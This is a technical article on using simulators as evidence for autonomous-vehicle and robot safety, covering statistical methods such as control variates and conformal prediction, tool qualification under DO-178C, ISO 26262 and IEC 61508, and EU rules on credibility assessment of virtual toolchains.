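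*Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022), for example, makes importance sampling more efficient by combining several test distributions to reduce the sampling error. But it still multiplies each result by the assumed frequency p(x), so an error in that frequency affects the estimated failure rate in the same way.

### Correcting an average with paired tests

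Developers can also use a simulator to make physical results more precise, without assuming that the simulator is right. Suppose that the scenarios in 100 physical tests happen to be unusually hard, so the car's average result looks too poor. If the car also does worse than usual in simulations of those 100 scenarios, the developer can tell that they were hard and adjust for it. Statisticians call this method *control variates*:

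estimate = mean real result + β × (simulator's overall mean − mean simulated result in the paired tests)

β sets the size of the adjustment. If the simulator overstates every gap between the car and a pedestrian by 2 metres, the error appears in both simulated means and cancels.

If the simulator's overall mean is known and β is chosen to minimize variance, the method multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. At ρ = 0.9 the factor is 0.19, so 100 paired tests are about as precise as 526 physical tests without simulation. In practice the developer estimates the overall mean from k extra simulated runs, and with n paired tests the factor becomes 1 − ρ² × k / (k + n).

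Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied this to real driving in *Sim2Val*, using a simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes. They estimated the car's average closest distance to another vehicle from 138 paired events at junctions and 781 extra simulated ones. The estimate's variance fell by 82.9%, and they calculate that matching this precision without simulation would take 807 real events.

The correlation in that comparison was 0.995, probably in part because the simulator had rebuilt the same drives that supplied the real results. A simulator that had to predict new drives might do much worse.

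The method helped far less with a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues compared how well it followed speed commands in simulation and in reality across 200 paired tests. The correlation was 0.07, so the variance fell by only 0.3%. They then trained a small model on some of the pairs to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command, which brought the reduction to about 6%. They say that matching this without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but that figure appears to leave out the pairs used for training. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so a 6% reduction is worth about 6% more tests.

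A more important limitation for safety is that the method estimates averages. A car can keep an average distance of 10 metres from other vehicles and still hit one occasionally. If none of the 138 real events included a collision, the 3/n rule would only give an upper limit of 2.2% on the collision rate. With no real collisions for comparison, the developer also could not estimate how well simulated collisions predict real ones. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that testing rare, severe outcomes is critical but outside the focus of their method.

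Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that *Sim2Val* calculates its confidence interval from an estimated variance, which can be too low when there are few pairs. When they tested *Sim2Val* using one simulator in place of reality, the interval sometimes contained the true value less often as they added simulated runs.

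Their own method, SureSim, gives intervals that are valid for any number of tests. One version adds an interval for the simulated average to an interval for the difference between real and simulated results, much like the two-part bound above. They tried it on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items and other objects, with 60 paired tests in each experiment.

| Robot controller and task | Correlation | Physical tests saved |
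|---|---|---|
| Controller trained on one object | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General controller, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General controller, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

The savings stopped growing after a few thousand simulated runs. Even with 50,000 runs, uncertainty in the paired differences limited how narrow the interval could be.

SureSim's guarantee also requires the simulated and real objects to come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues took the extra simulated objects from online libraries and removed those unlike anything in their real set, so the guarantee depends on how well the remaining objects represent the real ones.

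### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to put a margin around a new prediction. For example, a developer could take 99 paired braking tests, calculate how much the simulator overstated the final gap in each, and sort these errors from smallest to largest. For 95% coverage with n tests, the margin is the error at position (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up, which here is the 95th. If that error is 1.8 metres, the developer subtracts 1.8 metres from the simulated gap in the next test. The probability that the real gap will be at least as large as this reduced gap is at least 95%.

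This works because the new test's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 95% chance of being one of the 95 smallest. The tests must be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 was equally likely, but the simulator need not be accurate.

With 99 paired tests, the strongest guarantee possible from conformal prediction is 99%, with the largest error in those tests as the margin. A guarantee that fails only once in a million would need 999,999 paired tests. Conformal prediction is therefore useful for setting margins, but claiming a very low failure rate still requires physical data.

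The guarantee also generally holds on average across test cases and not for each scenario, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out. If 10% of tests take place at night, a margin that is large enough in 99% of daytime tests and only 59% of night-time tests still reaches 95% overall. The margin also depends on which tests the developer happened to use. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found in experiments that failure predictors for robots met the promised level on average, but many individual predictors did not.

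Calibrating on simulated data alone breaks the exchangeability assumption if real errors tend to be larger. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) describes this problem for software that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from camera images. Reliable labels exist only for synthetic images, so the margin is calibrated on those and is too small for real ones. The output still looks plausible, and nothing in it shows that the guarantee no longer holds.

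*Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026) also relies on simulated data and states that its predictions need physical validation before anyone relies on them on a real road. *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) instead claims that its simulated and real images are identically distributed. Its evidence is a plot showing that an image recogniser had similar confidence scores on both sets. But the plot covers only images the recogniser classified correctly, so it leaves out the errors that matter most for safety. Two sets of images can also produce similar scores but differ in many other ways.

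### Propagating uncertainty through a model

Another approach is to measure the errors of each part of the system and calculate how they combine. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW used this approach for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. The numbers in the paper are illustrative and are not BMW's results.

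In one example, a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. The team estimates each sensor's failure probability as (misses + 1) / (tests + 2), so that a clean record does not count as proof of perfection. This gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

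p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

Werling and colleagues calculate that testing the whole system without using its structure would take about 100,000 encounters to reach this estimate, 100 times as many.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that heavy spray hides the pedestrian from two sensors at once in 1 of every 1,000 encounters. The system's failure rate is then at least 0.001, about 90 times the estimate, yet a test of 1,000 encounters has a 37% chance of containing no such case. Using different kinds of sensor makes shared failures less likely but doesn't rule them out. The 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were written by separate programmers and still failed together. Werling and colleagues recommend modelling known shared causes separately, but note that rare failures provide little data for estimating how strongly the sensors' failures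 are linked.

For a complete driving scenario, the team draws random values for inputs such as the speed, the other vehicle's position and the sensor errors, then calculates whether a crash and an injury follow. In an example where another vehicle partly blocks the lane, 100,000 draws give an injury probability of 56 per million, plus or minus 11. With 10 million draws, the margin would shrink to about 1 per million. As the team notes, this interval covers only the risk in the model, so it doesn't account for a missing cause of failure or a wrong formula.

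The calculation also helps developers find the main causes of the risk. In the example, the estimated risk was about ten times the permitted amount, and most of it came from high speed, so the designers limited how much faster the car could go than traffic in the next lane. A developer can make a change like this without trusting the exact injury estimate.

Reeb, Patel and colleagues (2022) combine parts more cautiously in *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation*. At each stage, they look for the worst combination of inputs that is consistent with the measured difference between the simulated and real components, then pass the resulting difference to the next stage. This gives an upper limit on the real failure probability without a test of the complete system. Assuming the worst at every stage can make the limit much higher than the real rate. The method can still miss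 failures, such as those caused by hot brakes if nobody tested the brakes when hot, because in practice it considers only combinations of measurements that the developer already has.

### How much structure can add

The two-part bound ignores what the result in one scenario implies about others. Engineers can reasonably object that they often know how scenarios are related. If a car's brakes can stop it from 50 km/h, they don't need thousands of random tests to conclude that the brakes can stop it from 40 km/h. With this knowledge, a few physical tests can support conclusions about many more scenarios.

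Dividing encounters into classes shows how large the saving can be. Suppose road records show that a pedestrian steps out dangerously close to the car in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. The developer runs 300 physical tests drawn at random from this class, and the car passes them all. The 3/n rule limits the failure rate within the class to 1%, so these encounters contribute at most

0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001

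to the overall rate. Reaching the same figure with random encounters would take 3 million tests.

This calculation needs evidence for the frequency of 1 in 10,000. If the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the result is wrong by a factor of ten. The developer also needs evidence about the other 9,999 encounters, because physics can show that the car had room to stop, but not that its software recognised the pedestrian. Showing that the failure rate in ordinary encounters is below one in a million would still take about 3 million encounters without a failure. A fleet can collect ordinary encounters on real roads much more easily than dangerous ones, so separating the two kinds of encounter still saves a great deal of work.

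Zhao and colleagues agree that tests divided by class can support a failure rate if the calculation uses the frequencies within and between classes. *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) divides driving into relatively independent situations, such as different types of junction, but leaves extending the analysis to the whole system for future work. That extension needs evidence that a car's behaviour at one junction does not depend on what happened at the previous one.

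Physical laws can also connect tests at different speeds, as the braking formula does, but only if the developer has measured tyre grip and brake force across all the conditions the claim covers, including wet roads and hot brakes.

Another common assumption is that behaviour is *monotonic*, meaning that making a scenario easier never makes the result worse. If so, a developer could test only the hardest case in each class. The assumption is well supported for braking distance and speed, but much less so for a neural network. A closer pedestrian is larger in the image but may be partly outside it, and the network may never have learned to recognise a pair of legs. The pedestrian tests by Fremont and colleagues showed no simple monotonic pattern. A developer who relies on the assumption therefore needs a reason to expect the software to behave this way, and physical tests that include easier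 cases, chosen partly at random.

A weaker assumption is that the simulator's error changes smoothly. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) uses a limit on how fast the error can change, called a *Lipschitz constant*, to bound the error at points where it wasn't measured. For example, suppose a developer measures the error in stopping distance at 10 km/h intervals and knows that it changes by at most 0.1 metres per km/h. Every speed in between is within 5 km/h of a tested one, so the error there is at most 0.5 metres larger than at the nearest tested speed.

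The developer still has to justify the 0.1, and the steepest change in the measurements is not enough to do so, because the error may change faster between measured points. For brakes, an engineer can derive a limit from the mechanics. A pedestrian detector may switch from finding a person to missing one after a tiny change in the image, in which case no useful limit exists.

Assuming smoothness is easier to defend when the aim is to find failures. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) fits a statistical model to a small number of physical runs and uses it to look for failures that extensive simulation did not reveal. If the model wrongly predicts a failure, the developer wastes a physical test, but if the developer uses the same model to claim that no failures remain, a wrong prediction could put an unsafe car on the road.

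## Qualifying simulation software as a tool

The failure-rate calculations assume that the simulator's software works as its users think it does. If the collision detector misses collisions with cyclists, the failure count will be too low whichever statistical method the developer uses. Engineers have long had the same worry about other software they depend on, such as compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run. They deal with it through *tool qualification*, which means collecting evidence that developers can rely on a tool for a stated task in safety-related development.

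Safety standards in different industries share the principle that a tool needs scrutiny in proportion to its ability to introduce an error into the product or miss an existing one. A text editor needs little scrutiny because engineers read and test what they typed, but a compiler needs much more because hardly anyone reads its output.

### Aviation: DO-178C and DO-330

DO-178C, published in 2011 by the American standards body RTCA, is the main standard for aircraft software, and its companion DO-330 covers tools. In its guidance *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises both as an acceptable way to meet its rules, though not the only one.

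According to the testing company Rapita Systems, a developer has to qualify a tool if it performs one of the standard's required tasks and nobody checks its output. The amount of evidence needed depends on the tool qualification level (TQL), and TQL-1 is the most demanding. The TQL depends on which of three criteria the tool meets and on the aircraft software's level, which runs from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to D, where the effect would be minor.

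| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2. The tool could miss an error, and the developer uses its results to reduce or skip other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3. The tool could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

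A program that checks whether source code follows a coding standard falls under criterion 3. The program would fall under criterion 2 if the developer also used its results to skip some tests. Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* that DO-178C relies on several overlapping checks, so that one can catch what another missed. A developer who drops one of these checks because of a tool's results relies more heavily on the tool.

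At TQL-5, the user writes down what they need the tool to do and tests that it does it. TQL-4 also calls for requirements that describe every function in the tool, and evidence that the tool meets them. The supplier of a commercial tool may not provide these documents. In that case, Pothon writes, the user can still qualify the tool at TQL-5 and claim credit only for what it checks directly. A developer could keep using a commercial simulator on these terms but would still have to do the other tests.

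### Cars: ISO 26262

ISO 26262 deals with hazards from faults in a car's electronics and software, and its part 8 covers tools. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical and electronics manufacturers' association, describes how developers classify a tool. They first decide its *tool impact*. TI2 means that a malfunction could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one, and TI1 means that it could not. They then judge how likely they are to prevent or notice the malfunction, from TD1 (high confidence) to TD3 (low confidence). The combination gives the *tool confidence level* (TCL):

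| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The name "tool confidence level" (TCL) is confusing, because TCL3 marks the tools that need the most evidence, not those that deserve the most confidence. A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification* puts the company's own testing tool, Reactis, at TCL3 for most uses, because each of those uses has at least one possible error that would be hard to detect.

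The same tool can get different tool confidence levels (TCLs) in different companies. In ZVEI's example, a program that generates code is at TCL3 if nobody checks the code and at TCL1 if engineers fully verify it with tests, reviews and analysis. It is also at TCL1 if the developer generates the code again with a different program and compares the results, because the two programs are unlikely to fail in the same way. That reasoning is harder to accept for simulators, because two simulators can share an error, such as the same wrong brake settings.

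To qualify a tool at TCL2 or TCL3, developers can cite its successful past use, assess how the supplier developed it, test it, or choose one developed to a safety standard. Past use is weak evidence for a simulator unless somebody checked the results. CARLA was widely used for years before Fu and colleagues found that it missed collisions.

### Industrial equipment: IEC 61508

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has a simpler scheme. EL-Sayed's presentation *IEC 61508* (2024), from the certification company UL Solutions, describes three classes of tool. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, cannot contribute to the product's executable code or data. A T2 tool, such as one that measures test coverage, can fail to reveal a defect but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes directly or indirectly to the executable code or data.

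EL-Sayed criticises the current edition for not matching the qualification work to how serious the hazard is, and for not requiring an analysis of the risks from tool errors. The draft third edition he presented in November 2024 is closer to ISO 26262. For an automated tool that can introduce errors into the most critical functions, the required level is 1 if users would notice the errors in the tool's direct input or output, and rises to 4 if they have no such check.

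### One simulator, three uses

Vendors often sell qualification kits containing test reports and other evidence. But *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) points out that the user remains responsible for the qualification, which applies only to a specific application. A developer therefore cannot buy a simulator that is already qualified.

Suppose a developer uses one driving simulator to produce training images for a pedestrian detector, to rerun old tests after each software change, and to replace a track test of emergency braking. The table applies the standards' definitions to each use. DO-178C does not apply to cars, so its column treats the car's software as level A aircraft software. An assessor could reasonably disagree with several entries.

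| Use | DO-178C | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing training images | Criterion 1 (TQL-1), if the images count as part of the software | TI2; TCL1 to TCL3, depending on later tests with real images | T3 |
| Rerunning old tests, then repeating the same cases on a track before release | None if only the track results count as evidence; otherwise criterion 3 (TQL-5) | TI2 and TD1, so TCL1 | T2 |
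| Replacing the track test | Criterion 2 (TQL-4) or criterion 3 (TQL-5) | TI2 and usually TD3, so TCL3 | T2 |

The training images are the hardest to classify because they never go into the car themselves. The training program uses them to produce the network's weights, which do go into the car. Someone who reads DO-178C literally could apply criterion 1 to the training program and exempt the simulator, although a simulator that mislabels hidden pedestrians can damage the weights just as a faulty training program can. IEC 61508 covers this case better because T3 includes indirect contributions and data.

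Under ISO 26262, the tool error detection (TD) level for training images depends on how the developer later tests the detector. Thorough tests on real images could reveal a shortcut that the detector learned from synthetic ones, which would support TD1 or TD2. If the developer tests the detector only in the same simulator, those tests share the simulator's errors, and TD3 is the only defensible choice.

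Which DO-178C criterion applies to the track test depends on how the developer describes the decision. Criterion 3 applies if the simulator merely automates the braking test, but criterion 2 applies if its results justify dropping the physical test, because the developer is then skipping other work. A strict reader could argue that neither applies, because track and flight tests examine the whole vehicle and DO-178C covers only its software. Applying criterion 2 is the safest reading, since nobody will check the simulated result on a track.

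IEC 61508 puts a simulator used for testing in tool class T2 whether or not a track test follows, although an undetected simulator error is much more dangerous when there is no track test.

The FAA's guidance is more demanding about one narrow kind of simulation, in which developers build aircraft software from a computational model and run the model to check its design. If they want simulation to count towards the required reviews and analyses, the FAA expects them to list the objectives the simulation will meet and justify in detail how it fully meets each one. The same approach would require a developer using the driving simulator to explain why a simulated stop on a wet road can replace a real one, instead of claiming in general that the simulator is good enough for braking tests.

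### A fault-free simulator with the wrong tyre friction

ISO 26262's tool classification starts from a *malfunction* of the tool. If "malfunction" means a departure from the tool's specification, a simulator that correctly follows a wrong specification has no malfunction, and the analysis will miss the error.

Suppose a simulator's requirements state that, on wet asphalt, it shall calculate braking distance as

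d = v² / 2μg

with a friction coefficient μ of 0.8 and gravity g of 9.81 metres per second squared. Testers try 500 speeds, compare each answer with a separate calculation, and find no discrepancy above 1%. They repeat the tests on the computers that the developer will use and get the same results. The simulator passes.

On the real wet road, μ is 0.5. Leaving out the delay before the brakes engage, a car travelling at 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second) needs 28.3 metres to stop, but the simulator gives 17.7 metres. With a pedestrian 25 metres away, the simulated car stops with more than 7 metres to spare. The real one hits the pedestrian at

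√(16.7² − 2 × 0.5 × 9.81 × 25) ≈ 5.7 metres per second

or about 21 km/h. Another 500 tests would not reveal the error, because the testers calculate every expected answer with the same 0.8.

In many simulators, the user enters the friction value in a settings file. The simulator is then required only to use that value, so the qualification evidence does not cover the value itself. A team could therefore run a qualified simulator with the wrong friction.

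The problem is smaller for tools that deal only with software. Simulink is a program in which engineers design control software as diagrams of connected blocks, and *model checkers* search a design for any behaviour that breaks a rule. *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026) presents a test suite for such checkers that accounts for exactly how each type of block handles numbers. The suite could serve as a qualification kit, though it covers a limited set of features. Its expected answers follow from the definition of the Simulink language, so they don't have to be measured the way a braking distance on a real road does.

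EL-Sayed describes tool validation as testing a tool against the requirements that specify how it should behave, which is closer to what engineers usually call verification. For example, *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes a plan to treat an existing verification tool as a black box and qualify it with a set of test cases, because what mattered was whether it detected violations. A simulator reported to have passed "tool validation" may therefore have passed only tests of this kind.

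DO-330 goes somewhat further. Pothon describes two objectives, one for the user to review whether the tool's requirements are complete and relevant to the credit claimed, and one for the user to run the tool and see whether it meets the project's needs. A good reviewer would ask where the 0.8 came from, but one who finds it plausible could approve it, since neither objective, as Pothon describes it, involves measuring a tyre.

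*The trustworthiness of test environments*, from ASAM, an association that develops standards for automotive testing, treats tool qualification and model validation separately. Every part of the toolchain used to test safety-critical decisions needs qualification under ISO 26262, and engineers also have to validate the models by comparing their results with real experiments. Credibility assessors can then use both kinds of evidence to judge whether the toolchain is fit for a particular decision.

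Qualification still removes errors that would be hard to find by comparing a few simulated and real drives. Testing a requirement to report every contact, using glancing blows as well as direct hits, could have exposed CARLA's missed collisions. A requirement to place the requested number of pedestrians or report a failure would prevent an engineer from mistaking a quiet street for a crowded one. IEC 61508 also requires developers to record the T2 and T3 tools that generated items in the product's official set of files. These records could help an accident investigator find which simulator version a developer used years earlier.

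### Updates and game engines

Simulators change much more often than the conventional tools these standards were written for. IEC 61508 requires developers to qualify each new version of a support tool, and the FAA expects an impact analysis after a change to a qualified tool or the environment it runs in. Even a correction can change the evidence. For example, Zhou and colleagues' repair of a physics engine raised a robot controller's success rate.

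A developer can automate the qualification tests and rerun them after each update. They can also freeze one version for the tests that support a release and use newer versions to look for faults. The frozen version still has its original bugs, so the developer has to track any bugs found later and decide which old results they affect.

Many driving simulators run on game engines, which are designed mainly for speed and smooth play. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) repeated scenes with vehicles and pedestrians in the CARLA simulator and measured how much their paths varied between runs. Under some conditions, a path deviated from the average by up to 59 centimetres. The team considered 1 centimetre acceptable for tests set in city streets, and CARLA met that limit only when the computer ran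 at no more than 75% capacity and each run ended at the first collision.

These measurements come from an old version of CARLA, but they show that a qualification may have to specify how heavily the computer is loaded. Evidence from a lightly loaded computer may not apply to the same simulator on a busy server. The user would need to measure the variation on the server or limit its load.

The graphics hardware and its driver can affect a test's results even when the test doesn't use camera images. Chance and colleagues explain that some game engines set the length of the next physics step to the time the previous frame took. A new graphics driver that draws frames faster could therefore change how the virtual car moves, even if the simulator's own code stays the same.

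DO-330 has extra checks for *external components*, such as the routines that a tool uses to manage files and memory. According to Pothon, engineers check the interfaces of these components at TQL-1 and TQL-2 and test their functions only at TQL-1. A simulator used for testing would be at TQL-4 or TQL-5, so these checks would not apply to its graphics driver. The user's tests would exercise the driver indirectly, but only in the conditions that those tests included.

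Much of this software also comes from outside the safety industry. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that developers of automated vehicles often rely heavily on open-source tools and libraries that were not developed to ISO 26262. Developers who use them have to produce much of the evidence that a commercial supplier might provide.

### Chains of coupled tools

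A simulation toolchain can contain an error even if every program in it meets its own requirements. Suppose a traffic program reports the position of a car's centre, and the scoring program treats it as the position of the front bumper. The gap to a pedestrian ahead will appear about 2 metres too large, and tests of either program alone would not reveal the error.

*A taxonomy for quality in simulation-based development and testing of automated driving* (2021) distinguishes the quality of a single model from the quality of several models working together, and allows tool qualification at either level. Developers probably need qualification at both levels, because testing the complete chain of models can reveal the bumper mistake, while testing its parts makes it easier to find the cause and to cover unusual inputs.

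One tool's classification can also depend on another tool. A developer might classify a simulator as TCL1 because a separate program checks the positions after every run and catches missed collisions. ZVEI warns that removing a redundant tool from the chain may invalidate such an argument. An engineer who switches off the position check to save computing time therefore changes the simulator's classification, perhaps without knowing that it depended on the check.

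### Learned simulators

Qualification starts with requirements, which are difficult to write for a world model. A requirement such as "Generate realistic video of a wet street" is too vague to test. A developer could instead require that a pedestrian detector find at least 95% as many people in generated video as in matching real video. Unlike in the friction example, the expected answers for this test come from the real world, but the test covers only scenes for which the developer has real video.

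Updates to a world model are also harder to analyse. When a programmer changes 20 lines of an ordinary simulator, engineers can work out which functions use them and repeat the relevant tests. Retraining a world model to render snow better may also change how it renders cyclists in sunshine, so the developer has little basis for repeating only the snow tests.

### Standards for AI in vehicles and aircraft

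The main AI safety document for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It is a publicly available specification, which has less standing than a full international standard. ISO published it in December 2024 and now lists it as due for revision.

One of its chapters covers confidence in the frameworks and software tools that developers use to build AI models, with separate sections on AI development frameworks, other tools that support the safety work, and principles for training and evaluation. Another part covers virtual and physical testing. According to the introduction, detailed requirements were not possible because AI has so many applications and changes so quickly, so the document focuses on principles for a safety argument specific to each project.

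In *ISO/PAS 8800*, Validas, a company that sells tool-qualification services, interprets the ISO document of that name as applying ISO 26262's tool principles to AI development, including simulation environments. That reading is sensible, and it would bring the simulator that produces training images within the scope of qualification. But according to ISO's summary, the document gives no specific guidelines for software tools that themselves use AI methods, which leaves a gap for learned simulators. A developer can still apply the general principles to a world model but has to decide what its requirements should be and how much evidence is enough.

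Aviation's equivalent is ED-324 (also called ARP6983), which a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE is preparing for aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). A committee presentation in September 2025 gave a target publication date of June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), while EUROCAE's page for the committee, *WG-114*, had given 31 December 2026. It is unclear whether the final version has been published.

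Developers have DO-178C and DO-330, but they wrote their procedures around these standards long before neural networks performed aircraft functions. A company that trains such a network in simulation would have to agree with its regulator on whether the simulator needs qualification at TQL-1, at a lower level, or not at all.

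## Official rules on when simulated evidence counts

Even if a simulator's software has been qualified, an approval authority has to ask whether the models are accurate enough, whether the staff understand the models' limits, and which decisions the results can support before it counts a simulated pass towards approving a car. A *credibility assessment* combines these questions into a structured judgement of whether the simulation toolchain is fit for a given decision.

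The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) put such an assessment into EU law. It governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles that drive within a set area or on a fixed route, and in cars that park themselves. The United Nations published its own guidelines in 2024. In July of that year, *ADS* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), proposed turning them into binding provisions on virtual testing. UNECE hosts the forum where countries negotiate vehicle standards.

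### What the manufacturer submits

Under the EU rules, the manufacturer writes a *simulation handbook* that explains how it built, checked and used the toolchain. The table applies the regulation's five headings to the emergency-braking simulator described earlier, which is meant for speeds up to 50 km/h.

| Heading | What the manufacturer documents | Braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Each release, what changed and who accepted it | Which version of the brake model produced each result |
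| Experience and expertise | The skills of the people who validate and use the toolchain | The engineer running winter tests knows the tyre model's temperature limits |
| Data | Where the validation data came from and how engineers set the parameters | Measured stops on wet asphalt |
| Analysis and description | Purpose, assumptions, limits and the accuracy needed | Adult pedestrians in daylight |
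| Verification, validation and uncertainty | Code checks, comparisons with reality and the possible error in the results | Simulated and real gaps to the pedestrian, with a safety margin |

The manufacturer must store every version of the toolchain that produced data for certification, and be able to trace each result to the version and set-up that produced it. If a model includes randomness, the manufacturer must measure how much its results vary and make it possible to repeat a run exactly. A simulator whose results change with the load on the computer, as CARLA's did in the experiments described earlier, would need further work to meet that requirement.

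The rules on staff cover both the people who use the simulator and those who validate it, because a user can misuse even an accurate model if they don't know its limits. The manufacturer also has to explain why it trusts models and data from suppliers. The authority has little power to challenge the manufacturer's judgement of its staff's expertise, because the regulation doesn't allow the authority to substitute its own.

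For verification, these rules require the manufacturer to estimate the numerical errors that come from time steps, rounding and similar causes, and to keep them small enough not to affect validation. A developer who compared half-second steps with much shorter ones would find the 5-metre error in the earlier braking example. The manufacturer also has to vary the model's inputs to find which ones change the result most, and measure those with particular care.

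The manufacturer also has to run tests "demonstrating that no numerical/logical flaws affect the virtual models", which is a harder requirement to meet. Passing tests cannot prove that no flaws remain, as CARLA's missed collisions showed, so in practice an assessor can judge only whether the manufacturer tested thoroughly enough.

### Turning uncertainty into a margin

The EU regulation requires the manufacturer to estimate uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure, and to calculate how that uncertainty affects the result. If the result is too uncertain, the manufacturer must add a safety margin.

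Suppose that a car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. Its braking delay t is 0.4 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.05 seconds, and its deceleration a is 7 metres per second squared, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The stopping distance is

d = vt + v² / 2a ≈ 19.3 metres

The uncertain delay contributes 13.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.7 metres to the standard deviation of this distance. The uncertain deceleration contributes (v² / 2a²) × 0.5 ≈ 1.0 metres. If the two vary independently, the combined standard deviation is

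√(0.7² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.2 metres

A manufacturer that wanted a margin of two standard deviations would therefore count a simulated stop as a pass only if it left at least 2.4 metres to spare. The regulation does not specify whether to use two standard deviations, three or another rule.

The manufacturer should also try to separate *aleatory* uncertainty, which is variation that more knowledge cannot remove, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from not knowing enough. Tyre grip varies between wet roads however well the manufacturer measures it. If the manufacturer has tested only three wet roads, it also has only a rough estimate of the average grip, which testing more roads would improve.

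Uncertainty in the model's structure is the hardest to quantify. The regulation suggests comparing different kinds of model where possible. If a simple tyre model and a detailed one give stopping distances of 19 and 21 metres, the choice of model matters. If both give 19, they may still omit the same effect, such as brakes weakening when hot. The calculated margin would then be too small, even though the manufacturer followed the procedure correctly.

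### How accurate is accurate enough

The EU regulation sets no maximum difference between simulation and reality. The manufacturer chooses the metrics and the threshold, and must justify why its tolerance is acceptable for the purpose of the test. A single limit would be too strict for some uses and too loose for others, because the accuracy a simulator needs depends on what it is used for.

Because there is no official limit on simulator error, two manufacturers can validate similar simulators to different standards, and the authority has no figure to compare them with. An assessor who thinks a 2-metre tolerance is too generous has to win an engineering argument instead of pointing to a limit.

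The manufacturer also has some choice over which parts of the simulation to compare with reality. Validation may consist of "one or more" of four checks: on separate models, on the simulated vehicle in its environment, on the simulated sensors in their environment, or on everything together. A manufacturer could argue that separate checks are enough, but these would miss interactions between the parts, such as the effect of hard braking on the camera's view.

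The regulation requires more evidence of extrapolation than most manufacturers could provide. The validation scenarios must be sufficient for the toolchain to "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". A manufacturer might meet this requirement for braking distance, but could hardly do so for recognising pedestrians in fog. Assessors would do better to rely on the regulation's separate provision that the assessment should define the limits within which the virtual tool can be used.

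The manufacturer considers how badly people could be hurt and how strongly a model's results influence the ADS. Based on these two factors, some models clearly need the full assessment, some do not, and the assessor decides about the rest. According to the regulation, this approach comes from ISO 26262.

Technical guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has an appendix on the credibility of virtual toolchains. According to Siemens, which sells simulation software, it worked with the JRC and the Dutch vehicle authority from October 2022 to apply each step of the framework to automated valet parking. That was a sensible place to start because the cars move slowly in a limited space, though it tests the framework less than a robotaxi in city traffic would. The approach is also spreading to cars that still need a driver. A UN regulation on driver control assistance,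 available on EUR-Lex, has its own annex on toolchain credibility.

### What the assessor can check

The EU authority examines the handbook and may physically test the complete toolchain's predictions. It can also audit the manufacturer later, because the manufacturer must keep the handbook up to date for as long as it uses the toolchain. Results from an earlier credibility assessment may be carried over, which saves work but creates a risk if the simulator has changed. The assessor then needs to check which old comparisons still apply to the new version.

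The regulation's most important protection is that approval cannot rest on simulation alone. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of tests on a track and on real roads, except those outside the car's operational design domain. The authority chooses the speeds, targets and other details, so the manufacturer cannot just repeat the cases where its car does well.

In these tests, the car has to stay in its lane for at least five minutes with another vehicle driving close beside it. It has to avoid a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist dummy crossing at 15 km/h. It also has to cope when the vehicle ahead brakes to a standstill at 6 metres per second squared or more. Another test checks whether the car brakes too hard for something harmless, such as a small branch or a manhole cover.

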